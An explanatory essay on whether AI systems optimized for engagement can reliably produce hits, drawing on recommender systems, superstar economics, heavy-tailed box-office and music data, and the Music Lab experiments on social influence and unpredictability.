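# Can AI Trained to Maximize Attention Reliably Produce Hits?

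## The question and the ideas it rests on

A hit is a song, video, book or post whose share of attention is many times the average in its market. Works become hits partly because people like them and partly because other people have already chosen them, and social scientists have long tried to separate the two causes. AI systems can now write text, compose music and produce video cheaply, and the companies that run large feeds can quickly measure how an audience responds to each output. A company can therefore train a system directly on attention by measuring the response to each work and adjusting the system before it makes the next one. It is still unclear whether such a system could produce hits on demand or would only make its average output somewhat more attractive.

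### Making, distributing, measuring

A content generator is an AI system that produces text, images, music or video. A recommender system is software that decides which works each user sees and in what order. Both can use data on engagement, which is measurable attention to a work, such as clicks, plays, watch time, likes and shares. Engagement optimization means training a system, or selecting among its outputs, to increase measured engagement.

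The social network X is an example of how a recommender uses engagement. It released the code behind its feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the network. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for the code, a model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions. Because the score is based on what users are likely to do, it reflects whether they will be glad afterwards only to the extent that their actions reveal it.

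Companies also use engagement to choose between whole systems. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix recommender that builds a user's entire homepage in one pass. In an A/B test, Netflix gave the new and existing systems to randomly chosen groups of users and compared the results. The new system raised the company's core engagement metric by 0.24%. Even a gain this small matters because the old system was already highly tuned and Netflix uses this metric to decide what to launch.

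Neither of these systems makes anything, but Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has combined recommendation with generation. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company deployed for advertising on a platform with over 400 million daily users. The system first turns every existing video into a string of codes, some for content (what the video is about) and some for style (its rhythm and atmosphere). The recommender then uses a user's history to predict the codes of a video that this user would want. The system can pass those codes to a second model, rather than look up the closest match in its library as an ordinary recommender would. The second model writes shot-by-shot instructions, and AI agents turn those into a finished video with sound, subtitles and effects.

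The generator's main training reward comes from users' clicks, likes and purchases, with video quality and fit to the user's interests as constraints. Because real reactions are sparse and slow to arrive, the system also uses reactions predicted by the company's own ranking models. In live tests, the full system raised ad revenue by 1.87% over a strong recommender that only retrieved existing videos. About half of that gain came from the better coding scheme, without any generated videos, so generation and its associated training added roughly one percent.

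Other companies are moving in the same direction. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says the boundary between selecting existing items and creating new ones is blurring. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's feeds had so far drawn on two large sets of content: posts from friends and followed accounts, and posts from creators the user does not follow. He said Meta's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

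*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) places such systems in a wider theory. It treats culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect how they behave. Culture in this sense evolves through variation, as different songs, jokes and recipes exist; transmission, as people pass them on; and selection, as people adopt some more than others. Machines now take part in all three. Generators add variation, chatbots transmit what they have absorbed from human writing, and recommenders change which existing works spread and survive. Human makers respond by producing more of what they expect to be widely distributed. The theory also includes drift, in which what is common changes by chance rather than because of anyone's preferences.

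### Two songs released on the same day

Suppose two songs, "Harbour" and "Lanterns", come out on the same morning on the same streaming app. (All the numbers here are made up.)

Quality means how much people like a work when they judge it without knowing what others chose. If 100 people listen to each song alone, without seeing any charts, and 60 like "Harbour" while 50 like "Lanterns", then "Harbour" has the higher quality. This definition leaves out critics' opinions and lasting merit, and researchers measure quality in different ways.

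Appeal means how likely people are to try a work on first sight, before they know whether they like it. "Lanterns" has the better title and cover, so of 100 people who see the two songs side by side, 55 tap "Lanterns" and 45 tap "Harbour". If about half of the "Lanterns" listeners and 60% of the "Harbour" listeners like what they hear, "Lanterns" ends up with 27 or 28 likes and "Harbour" with 27, which is almost no difference. But a company that optimizes for taps will make more songs like "Lanterns", while one that optimizes for the share of listeners who enjoy the song will make more like "Harbour".

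If the app displays play counts, listeners can be subject to social influence, the effect of other people's visible choices on one's own. This requires earlier choices to see, so suppose the first four listeners choose by the cover alone. "Lanterns" will lead by three plays to one, or four to none, about 39% of the time. The two will tie about 37% of the time, and "Harbour" will lead about 24% of the time, despite its duller cover. The fifth listener sees whichever counts chance has produced and may well follow them.

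If the fifth and sixth listeners also choose the leading song, its lead grows. This is cumulative advantage, in which a work becomes more popular because it is already popular. Recommenders can strengthen the effect. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research on X's "who to follow" suggestions, which disproportionately helped the accounts that were already the most popular. This can happen even when people choose sensibly, because a play count is real evidence of what others found worth trying, although a count from only four people is very weak evidence.

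Path dependence means that the final outcome depends on the order of early events, including chance ones. If the release day were rerun with the same songs and listeners, but the listeners arrived in a different order, the other song might win. Cumulative advantage doesn't guarantee path dependence. If "Harbour" were so much better that it overtook "Lanterns" from any start, its lead would still help it gain more listeners, but the order of arrival would not decide the winner.

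These cases are hard to distinguish using a single history. The usual textbook example of path dependence is VHS, a videotape format that beat its rival Betamax after an early lead attracted rental shops and manufacturers. But VHS tapes also recorded for longer, so VHS might have won without the early lead.

### Three questions that people confuse

"Can AI produce hits?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

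A/B tests can show whether AI raises the average engagement of what it makes, because they compare averages across large groups. The Kuaishou result is of this kind. It is a revenue gain over many showings of many ads, so it doesn't show whether any single video became a hit.

Testing whether AI can make a particular work a hit would require naming the work beforehand and counting how often such predictions came true. AI-made songs have already reached the music charts, which shows that machine-made works can become hits, but not whether anyone could have picked those songs in advance. Raising the average may also do little to make a particular work a hit. If one song in a thousand becomes a hit and a generator doubles the odds, 998 songs in every thousand would still fail, even though that improvement would be far larger than the gains at Netflix and Kuaishou. Hits are also defined relative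 to the rest of their market, so if every record label used the same generator, all songs might become more engaging while hits stayed as rare as before.

Can the owner of the AI capture a large share of all attention, counting everything the owner makes or distributes? Someone with 100,000 songs that get 300 plays each has 30 million plays and no hit. The owner of the streaming app is in an even better position, because the app profits whether "Harbour" or "Lanterns" wins. Meta reported that the time people spent on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026 rose by a double-digit percentage from the year before, and credited most of the increase to better recommendations. It could improve its recommendations without knowing which video would be the hit of the summer.

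Personalization pulls the last two questions further apart. A video that a system makes for one viewer can hold that viewer completely and still never be a hit, because nobody else sees it. (Kuaishou's system does reuse its generated videos for users with matching codes, so in practice each can have more than one viewer.)

### Irresistible by design, or obvious only afterwards

People who think about this tend to start from one of two expectations. The first is that optimization will work, perhaps horribly well.

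Discussion usually starts with the word "slop", which *41 posts tagged “slop”*, a page of Willison's weblog, defines as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". In *Aransentin's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Aransentin predicts something more potent, "hyperslop". An optimizer would adjust a content generator's settings. Some settings might be legible, such as colour saturation or cuteness, and others might be numbers inside the model that people can't interpret. The optimizer would try a small change on some users, keep it if engagement rose by a statistically reliable amount, and start the next test. Separate optimizers would then run for teenagers, for each subculture, and eventually for each user, if content gets cheap enough. As evidence, Aransentin notes that years of A/B testing have pushed YouTube thumbnails towards staring, open-mouthed faces. Cheap generation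 would apply the same pressure to the whole work, thousands of times faster.

Other forum writers call such content "hyperpalatable", a term they take from food. They argue that a generator can load images and videos with symmetry, cuteness, sex appeal and easy legibility, just as manufacturers load snacks with the salt, fat and sugar that humans evolved to crave. Low cost also helps this content spread, because it suits the people who most want to go viral, whether for money or for propaganda. Ridiculousness helps too, since mockery counts as engagement. As more of this material competes for attention, any work has to be more palatable to survive.

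The argument has some support from outside the forums. Brinkmann and colleagues note that platforms often maximize engagement for profit, and that this can favour emotionally and morally charged material, which people naturally pay attention to. Some video makers already work in a similar way. ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) summarizes fieldwork by Jiaru Tang and colleagues among makers of AI videos in China between 2023 and 2025. They copy formats that have already gone viral, test variations and quickly drop whatever fails. A typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week, and some formats have drawn tens of millions of views.

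Sceptics on the forums reply that artists and propagandists have always tested public taste, that the internet had already turned this into trial and error on a huge scale, and that trend-chasers wear out every trend by producing too much of it. They think AI speeds up a familiar process. Defenders answer that a large enough speed-up makes the process different in kind.

The second expectation comes from the sociologist Duncan Watts. In *The Anti-Predictor*, a Scientific American interview about his 2011 book *Everything Is Obvious*, Watts argues that success looks predictable mostly because we explain it after the fact. The book opens with a trick by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who described a finding that soldiers from the countryside were happier in the Second World War than soldiers from cities. Readers find this obvious because they assume rural men were used to hardship. The real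 finding was the opposite, which would have seemed just as obvious to them.

Watts has the same suspicion about explanations of hits. In a 2012 radio interview, *More Like the Mona Lisa than Everything Else*, he said that people credit the Mona Lisa's fame to its attributes, although many unknown paintings share them. Looking only at winners makes this problem worse because it leaves out the failures with the same attributes. Looking for special people who start trends doesn't help much either. Watts found that the overwhelming majority of Twitter messages got no retweets, and that users who had been influential before were not reliably influential again. His view draws on experiments that ran the same music market several times. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated these experiments with a different pool of participants and got similar results.

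He thinks some things are predictable. In the interview he offers to bet $100 that a book about a boy wizard has a better chance of becoming a bestseller than one about differential equations. Follower counts and past success on Twitter also matter on average. But he says people are bad at weighing the relevant factors against each other, and that the predictions they most want are "precisely the ones we can't make".

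Watts was speaking in 2011 about human forecasters, but a generator with millions of A/B tests might be good at weighing many small factors against each other. If hits are hard to predict because people weigh these factors badly, more data and better models should make them easier to predict. But some of the difficulty may be inherent unpredictability, the variation in success that remains even when everything about the works and the audience is known. For example, even a perfect model of "Harbour", "Lanterns" and every one of their listeners would not predict who opens the app first.

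## Why a few works take most of the attention

Whether it matters who opens the app first depends on why a few works get most of the attention. Economists have two main explanations. Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that stars are somewhat better than their rivals, and that modern markets give far greater rewards to those with a small lead. Moshe Adler replied in *Stardom and Talent* (1985) that stars are often no better than many little-known artists. His 2005 survey of the same title reviews both explanations and the attempts to test them.

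### Rosen: a small lead and a large prize

Rosen starts by observing that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Three mediocre songs don't add up to one wonderful song, and they take three times as long to hear. People will therefore give up quite a lot for something only a little better.

When singers could only perform live, the best singer in the country could fill one hall a night, and people who couldn't get in went to hear somebody else. Recording removed that limit. Another copy of a song costs almost nothing to make, so the best singer can serve the whole country, and other singers lose their audiences.

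In symbols, let q be a singer's quality, m(q) the size of the audience, and v the extra amount each listener would pay for one more unit of quality. A slight improvement lets the singer charge every listener a little more, so profit π rises with quality at the rate

π′(q) = v · m(q).

Better singers also have larger audiences, so m(q) grows with q and the slope gets steeper: π″(q) = v · m′(q) > 0. The curve is therefore convex, meaning that each further bit of quality is worth more than the last. The same improvement earns a club singer v from each of 200 people, and a star v from each of two million.

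Most feeds charge their users nothing, so it helps to redo the argument with attention in place of money. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, uses a standard formula for how people divide their choices. Leaving aside people who choose nothing, it gives work i the share

share of i = e^(βqᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βqⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the works and β measures how strongly people respond to differences in quality. Suppose there are ten songs, nine with a quality of 1.00 and one with 1.05, and β is 80. The better song then draws e⁴, or about 55, times as many plays as any one rival. That gives it 86% of the market for a 5% advantage. With a 1% advantage it would have had 20%, and with none, 10%.

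This result depends heavily on the made-up value of β. If β is 20, the same 5% advantage brings only 23% of the plays. A small advantage wins a large share of the plays only where people notice small differences and largely agree about them, which is more plausible for the sharpness of a video than for the charm of a song.

Lex Borghans and Loek Groot raised a different objection, that a small lead can bring an artist the whole audience but only a small payment from each listener. Suppose listeners value artist A's music at $1 and artist B's at $2, and copies cost nothing to make. If B charges $1.50, A can charge 25 cents and win every listener, because listeners then gain 75 cents from A and only 50 cents from B. B can't safely charge more than $1, the difference between the two values. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a free feed, where A has no price to cut, so Rosen's argument is,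 if anything, stronger for attention than for income.

### Adler: stars among equals

Adler thinks that many artists have enough talent for stardom, but that audiences need to have a few stars in common. People enjoy art more when they know more about it. They learn about it by listening, talking with friends, and reading about the artist, and it is easier to find friends to talk to and articles to read when the artist is popular. So even a listener with no interest in fashion has a reason to choose what others have chosen.

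Suppose several artists are equally talented. People who want to try someone new pick among them at random, and by chance one artist ends up with a few more listeners than the others. She is now slightly more rewarding to follow, so some of the others' listeners switch to her, which makes her more rewarding still. This is also cumulative advantage, but it has a different cause. The play count of "Lanterns" was only evidence about the song, whereas in Adler's theory popularity itself makes a song more enjoyable.

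The winner will also look more talented than she is. Hardly any listeners know a star and an unknown equally well, which makes a fair comparison difficult. A fan who has listened to the star for years and the unknown for five minutes will probably conclude that the unknown isn't as good. Ratings collected after a work has become famous are therefore a doubtful measure of its quality.

Some artists try to buy an early lead. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get them onto bestseller lists, and musicians who pay for radio play. But chance can be enough. In the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, organizers draw the order of performance at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order affects the results, and that pianists who place well have more success afterwards. This is good evidence that an arbitrary early advantage can have a lasting effect on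 a career, but weaker evidence for Adler's mechanism, because audiences may simply trust the judges.

### Heavy tails in music and film

Both theories imply that success will be very unequal. In *A Stochastic Model of Superstardom*, Chung and Cox (1994) tested a model in which talent plays no role against data on American pop music. They counted how many Gold Records, an award for high sales, each performer earned between 1958 and 1989. In the model, consumers buy records one after another. Each consumer has a small fixed probability of buying a record that nobody has bought before. Otherwise, she picks among records that others have already bought, and she is twice as likely to choose a record with twice as many past buyers.

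The version of the model that Chung and Cox used predicts that a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of performers will have exactly k Gold Records. Half should have one, a sixth two, and a twelfth three. About two thirds of the performers had one or two, as the model predicts. Chung and Cox concluded that superstars could exist among people of equal talent.

Spierdijk and Voorneveld (2007), in *Superstars without talent?*, pointed out that this version of the model makes sense only if nobody ever buys a new record. They also allowed other versions and used stricter tests, but the model still failed for roughly the top 6% of performers, predicting more success for the biggest stars than they had. A variant with one more parameter did fit the Gold Records well, so some kind of snowball effect remains possible, but the simplest one is too strong.

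Box-office revenue is also very unequal. *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. The average film took $17.0 million at the US and Canadian box office, in 1982–84 dollars, but the median film took only $6.9 million and lost money in cinemas. Among films that took at least $40 million, the fraction that took more than $x million was close to (40/x)^1.91. By this formula, about 27% of the films that pass $40 million also pass $80 million, and about 27% of those pass $160 million.

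Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because results become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since each further step up is much rarer than the one before, and nobody is twice the average height. Under the film formula, a film that has already taken $100 million will finish at about $210 million on average, although half of such films will finish below $144 million.

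De Vany and Walls conclude that the variance of film revenue is infinite and that revenue forecasts therefore have "zero precision", but this is a stronger claim than their data support. Although an exponent below 2 implies infinite variance, their estimate of 1.91 is only just below 2, and for films without stars they got 2.26. The data do support the milder conclusion that a few films largely determine the average. There are also some regularities in the data. Films with a famous actor, director, writer or producer had a median revenue of $32.5 million, against $4.9 million for the rest, though they also had bigger budgets and wider releases. These advantages don't guarantee that a particular film will succeed. *Waterworld* starred Kevin Costner, had a $175 million budget and opened on over 2,000 screens, but it earned barely a quarter as much as *Home Alone*, which had no stars and opened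 on about half as many screens.

Averages can mislead badly in such markets. Suppose a record label uses a generator to release 1,000 songs, of which 999 get 300 plays each and one gets 10 million. The average is about 10,300 plays, which is far from what any of the songs got. If a rival's songs all get 450 plays, they beat 999 of the label's 1,000 songs, yet their average is less than a twentieth of the label's. The A/B tests at Netflix and Kuaishou avoid the worst of this problem because they compare groups of users, and one user can only watch so much in a day. When a company compares generators by the average success of their works, there is no similar limit on how much one hit can raise the average.

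Heavy tails do not show whether Rosen or Adler is right, however. Günther Schulze objected that Chung and Cox's snowball is also consistent with consumers who choose on talent. Similarly, Adler reads the finding that Italian footballers' incomes are more unequal than their measured ability as a possible sign that spectators prefer players they already know, but Rosen's convex curve implies the same pattern. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, found a heavy tail with an exponent of about 2 in what online creators earn on Patreon, where fans pay them directly. Patreon does little to promote anyone, so these earnings mostly reflect popularity on YouTube, Instagram and similar platforms. They infer a rich-get-richer process, but the shape of the tail alone can't rule out that the richest creators are also the best.

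A direct test of Rosen's prediction would need a measure of talent. William Hamlen used the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that record sales rise less than proportionally with it, whereas Rosen predicted they would rise more than proportionally. But as Schulze replied, a rich voice may not be what people want from a rock singer.

### If everyone can make something good

If AI lets every producer make work of similar quality, Rosen's theory implies that the division of the market depends on how small the remaining differences are. If the best song's lead in the ten-song example shrinks from 5% to 0.5%, its share falls from 86% to 14%, and the market becomes fairly equal. If one company's system reliably stays 5% ahead, that company takes nearly the whole market, but no single song it makes will necessarily dominate.

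In Adler's theory, one artist becomes the star even when others are equally good, and nobody can tell which one by examining the works. A slightly better song that arrives late may fail because listeners who switched to it would lose the benefit of what they know about the star and the people they discuss her with. Content made for a single viewer has a similar disadvantage, since nobody else has seen it and can discuss it, unless a chatbot can fill that role.

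Some recent evidence suggests that AI can already compete on quality. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people improve simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, a language model wrote the instructions in a single message, without trying the game. Players tested the games and stated how much they would pay to play each one instead of its basic version. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those made by amateurs. They also offered less for games by professional designers and content creators than for the AI's. Players couldn't tell who had designed a game unless they were told.

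These players saw no popularity counts, so the result reflects quality. The AI's ten-cent lead in average valuation is also far more than 5%, but individual valuations varied a great deal. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen valuation of an AI game beats one of an amateur's game only about 59% of the time. In Rosen's theory, the outsized rewards go to a producer who is reliably better, and this AI was better only on average. Still, there was no standout group of human designers whose games beat the AI's best.

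Books are further behind. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that Amazon books with AI-written text get less use per title than other books, although the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Nearly two thirds of the gap disappears when books by the same author are compared, because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. But the paper measures quality mainly by how many ratings a book has collected, which also reflects whatever luck and imitation contributed to its sales.

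Cheap production also changes who competes. Robert Frank and Philip Cook, in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), worried that the huge rewards at the top of such markets tempt too many people to try. Rosen replied that most people learn their odds quickly and quit. With AI, trying may cost so little that they don't need to quit. In Catovic's model of software, which would apply equally to songs, producers keep entering until the average work only just covers its cost. If songs earn a cent per play, that happens at an average of 10,000 plays per song when each costs $100 to make, and at 100 plays when each costs $1.

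Catovic then combines the two theories of stardom. The chance that the next bit of attention goes to work i is proportional to xᵢʳ · e^(βqᵢ), where xᵢ is the work's existing popularity, qᵢ is its quality, and r and β set how strongly each attracts attention. If r is zero, only quality counts, as in Rosen's theory, and if all works are equally good, only popularity counts, as in Adler's. Catovic expects AI to both lower average returns and concentrate success. The fall in average returns follows almost directly from arithmetic, but the concentration depends on the values of r and β in real markets, which the model takes as given.

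Each theory also leaves a gap that matters for AI. Rosen assumes that everyone knows the quality of every work and that luck plays no part in success, so he doesn't explain how listeners would find the best of a million new songs. Glenn MacDonald partly filled this gap in 1988 with a model in which audiences learn from a performer's track record, but a new song doesn't have one. Adler explains why somebody wins, but not how much better a newcomer must be to overcome bad luck. He also doesn't explain why stars ever fade, since the first star would still be on top if only popularity mattered.

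Sales figures from a single history can't show how much of a work's success comes from quality and how much from luck. Watts and his colleagues ran repeated music markets, which help separate the two, and found that social influence produces part of the concentration of success at the top that Rosen attributed to talent.

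## Experiments that run the same cultural market several times

Nobody can release a real song twice and compare the results. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market and ran several copies of it at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005 it drew 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults from the website Bolt.

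A participant who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one star to five, and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned people to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split the social influence group into eight "worlds". Download counts in each world started at zero and included only downloads by people in that world. Each world had about 700 participants, and the independent condition had about 1,400. Participants did not know that other worlds existed.

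Salganik and colleagues ran this whole design twice. In experiment 1, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In experiment 2, it listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. (People in the independent condition of experiment 2 saw the same kind of column, but in random order and without counts.)

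The counts clearly affected which songs people tried. Salganik and Watts report that participants in experiment 1 had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was most popular at the time, and about a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In experiment 2, those chances were almost 50% and 5%. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none.

*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) reports download counts for individual songs. In experiment 1, "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky got 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads in the eight worlds, an average of 23. The independent condition had twice as many people and produced 44 downloads, which is almost the same rate. Social influence therefore had almost no effect on the song's average downloads, but it made the result in any one world much less certain. Some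 variation would have appeared anyway because different people took part in each world, but the counts typically differed from the average by about eleven downloads, compared with the five or so expected if everyone had chosen independently.

### Putting numbers on inequality and luck

The researchers measured success by market share, a song's fraction of all the downloads in its world. If song i has dᵢ downloads, its share is

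mᵢ = dᵢ / Σₖ dₖ.

For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all songs are equally successful, towards 1, when one song takes everything. With S songs, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S · Σₖ mₖ).

The numerator adds up the differences in share between all pairs of songs, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales the result. If a market had only two songs, "Harbour" and "Lanterns", and they split the downloads 75 to 25, the numerator would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the denominator 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, so G would be 0.25.

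In experiment 1, G was 0.24 in the independent condition and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In experiment 2, it was 0.19 in the independent condition and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. Visible counts therefore raised inequality in all sixteen worlds, and every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than every world in experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the gap in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Nigeria.

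The measure of unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in two different worlds. For song i and W worlds,

uᵢ = (sum of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k) / (W(W − 1)/2),

where mᵢⱼ is the song's share in world j. The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ over all songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. For "This Upcoming Winter", two worlds differed by about 13 downloads on average, or 1.6 percentage points in a world of average size. That is a lot for a song whose share in the independent condition was only 2.8%.

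There was only one independent group, so the researchers randomly split it into two halves of about 700 people, compared them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The differences between halves show how much outcomes vary just because the participants are different. In both experiments, the worlds with visible counts differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, though this increase falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

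This is the main experimental evidence for inherent unpredictability. The eight worlds had the same songs, starting point and kind of audience, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the audience would have had to make the same forecast for all eight. But "This Upcoming Winter" did four times as well in one world as in another.

### The best songs and the middling ones

Salganik and colleagues used a song's market share in the independent condition as the measure of its quality. This is reasonable, but market share also partly reflects the appeal of the names, because participants chose what to hear from the names alone, so few would discover a good song with a dull title. Songs of higher quality did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

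The best songs varied most in market share, while middling songs varied most in rank. Both patterns follow from the inequality of the market. In a hypothetical world with 800 downloads, the top four songs might have 90, 70, 50 and 40, while twenty songs in the middle have between 10 and 15 each. If the top song got 60 downloads instead of 90, it would lose almost four percentage points of market share but only fall to second place. If a middling song got 15 instead of 10, it would gain little more than half a point but could pass most of the other nineteen.

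The variation in share matters more to anyone who wants to manufacture hits, because share defines a hit. If a generator could reliably make the best song in the market, its songs would be fairly safe from complete failure but would also have the widest range of outcomes. Salganik and Watts suggest that failure is easier to predict than success.

Averages over many worlds were much more predictable than results in a single world. A song's average rank in the eight worlds of experiment 1 had a correlation of 0.93 with its average rank in experiment 2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So changing the menu hardly affected which songs tended to lead, but greatly increased the size of their lead. Rosen's theory doesn't easily explain the larger lead, since the songs were identical, the listeners were similar, and the only change was how prominently the site displayed popularity. A record label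 can release a song in only one world, so it can't count on getting the average result.

### Unknown bands and small markets

Real listeners often know the artist already, but Salganik and colleagues chose bands that their participants were unlikely to know. They drew the bands from about 1,000 paying members of a music-hosting site and removed any that toured widely or had many page views. They then showed the final list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognized any of the bands. In a survey, 14% of participants said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented, while only about 11% said so of two real bands from the same pool.

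Music Lab had no critics, advertising or fans, which made the experiment cleaner but the market less realistic. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in markets that have them. They may be right, but fame also gives forecasters useful information. In De Vany and Walls's data, films with a famous name attached had a much higher median revenue than the rest. The Music Lab results therefore apply best to newcomers, including AI-made songs from unknown accounts, and less well to the next single by an established star.

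The market was also small, with only 48 songs, because no more would fit legibly on a screen. The researchers expect that more songs would have increased both inequality and unpredictability, since people could then have tried only a smaller fraction of them. They also expect that songs of more similar quality would have produced less inequality but more unpredictability. They tested neither conjecture. If both are right, generators that add many works of similar quality to a market would make its winners harder to predict, and could either increase or reduce inequality.

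Another worry is that 700 people per world may be too few for the better songs to end up ahead. Inequality and unpredictability had both levelled off by the end of the experiments, which suggests that more participants would not have changed much. But there is also evidence that the rankings were slowly correcting. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, following a method that Arnout van de Rijt had applied to the same data, and compared the ranking of the songs in each half with the ranking in the independent condition. The average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half in experiment 1, and from 0.58 to 0.66 in experiment 2. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

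So listeners did gradually find the better songs, even when they saw misleading counts. This weakens the claim that early luck permanently decides which songs win, but early luck can still do harm because many songs get only a few days of attention. In experiment 2, the choices of the first 30 participants in a world predicted later market shares better than song quality did. In experiment 1, where popularity was less prominent, quality was the better predictor.

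Hashemi and colleagues also replaced the human audience with 13 language models, each of which played thousands of listeners with assigned backgrounds and musical tastes. These simulated listeners read the titles and lyrics of 48 AI-generated songs and recommended the ones they liked. Visible counts pulled their recommendations away from their independent choices more than they had for people, on average about nine times as much when the songs were in random order and four times as much when the most popular came first. The recommendations also didn't reliably move back towards quality.

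The task differed from Music Lab in several ways, so part of this gap may not be about AI. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the sorted version, so newer models may do better still. But a company that tests songs on simulated listeners should be careful about letting those listeners see one another's choices.

### Popularity or position?

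Experiment 2 has a more serious problem. Sorting the songs by downloads made the counts more prominent, but it also put the leading songs at the top of the page, where people tend to start reading. Participants may have just clicked on the first songs they saw, rather than responding to the download counts.

This can't explain experiment 1, in which each participant saw the songs in a different random order and the counts alone raised the Gini coefficient from 0.24 to about 0.34. In experiment 2, counts and sorting together raised it from 0.19 to about 0.50, so sorting probably contributed more than the counts did. Tad Hogg and Kristina Lerman found that position had about twice the impact of social influence, and Andrés Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking by popularity added more unpredictability than social influence did. Hashemi and colleagues also think people's susceptibility to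 the counts themselves may be substantially weaker than the raw results of experiment 2 suggest.

The objection changes the explanation more than the conclusion. If a site ranks works by popularity, early leaders gain from their lead whether or not anyone cares what other people like. But the objection does mean that some of the luck comes from the site's design, which its owner can change. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses mathematical models to argue that ranking by quality instead would make such a market predictable.

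### The same songs, different listeners

Teenagers may be unusually keen to follow one another, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with people who had taken part in an unrelated study. The new experiment had 2,930 participants, two worlds with visible counts and one independent condition. About 63% of the participants were 25 or older, compared with 10% in experiment 2, and most were men. They liked the songs less than the participants in experiment 2 did and listened to about twice as many.

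Visible counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. Inequality was about as high as in experiment 2, but unpredictability was somewhat lower. Salganik and Watts suspect it was lower because people listened to more songs, so fewer good ones went unnoticed.

The most popular songs changed with the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older listeners.

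Salganik and Watts then asked how much market research would help a record executive predict the songs' market shares. They measured error by adding up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of all 48 songs. In experiment 2, an executive who knew nothing and predicted the same share for every song would have had an error of 0.77. One who knew the shares in the independent condition, which is like having a perfect audience survey, would have had an error of 0.65, only 16% lower. In the repeat, the error was 38% lower. Knowing how the songs had done in a world with the other audience was almost useless. It reduced the error by 2% when the first audience was used to predict the second, and increased it by 3% when the roles were reversed.

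The 16% probably understates what a good forecaster could do. Shares were far more equal in the independent condition than in the worlds with visible counts, so forecasts based on them were bound to be too low for the winners. A forecaster who knew this could have spread the predictions further apart, but that wouldn't have shown which of several good songs would win in a particular world.

### Ten songs and plenty of time

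In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) report an experiment of this kind that found no effect of popularity on what people chose. In 2016, they brought 1,107 people, nearly all university students, into supervised computer rooms. The participants could listen to ten American hits of the 1960s, which hardly any of them knew, and buy up to two downloads at €0.99 each with the researchers' money.

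A control group saw the songs without any sign of popularity. Other groups saw star ratings, download counts or a personal recommendation based on what similar people had bought. None of these significantly changed any song's share of the downloads. People who saw download counts played songs 14.6 times on average, compared with 13.0 in the control group, but their extra listening didn't favour the popular songs.

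A fifth group saw the songs in a scrollable list that showed only three at a time, with the control group's favourites at the top. This arrangement did distort the market: every song's share of listening changed significantly, and the top two songs together took 45% of the downloads. Antenore and colleagues conclude that people use popularity as a shortcut when exploring is a chore and make up their own minds when it is easy.

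Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) offer a more specific explanation in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*. People in a music market first decide which songs to try and then which to keep. Coco Krumme and colleagues had earlier analyzed the Music Lab data and found that social influence affected only the first decision. With ten songs and plenty of time, participants could try everything, so that decision hardly mattered. Epstein and colleagues add that a supervised room encourages people to concentrate more than they usually would on a website.

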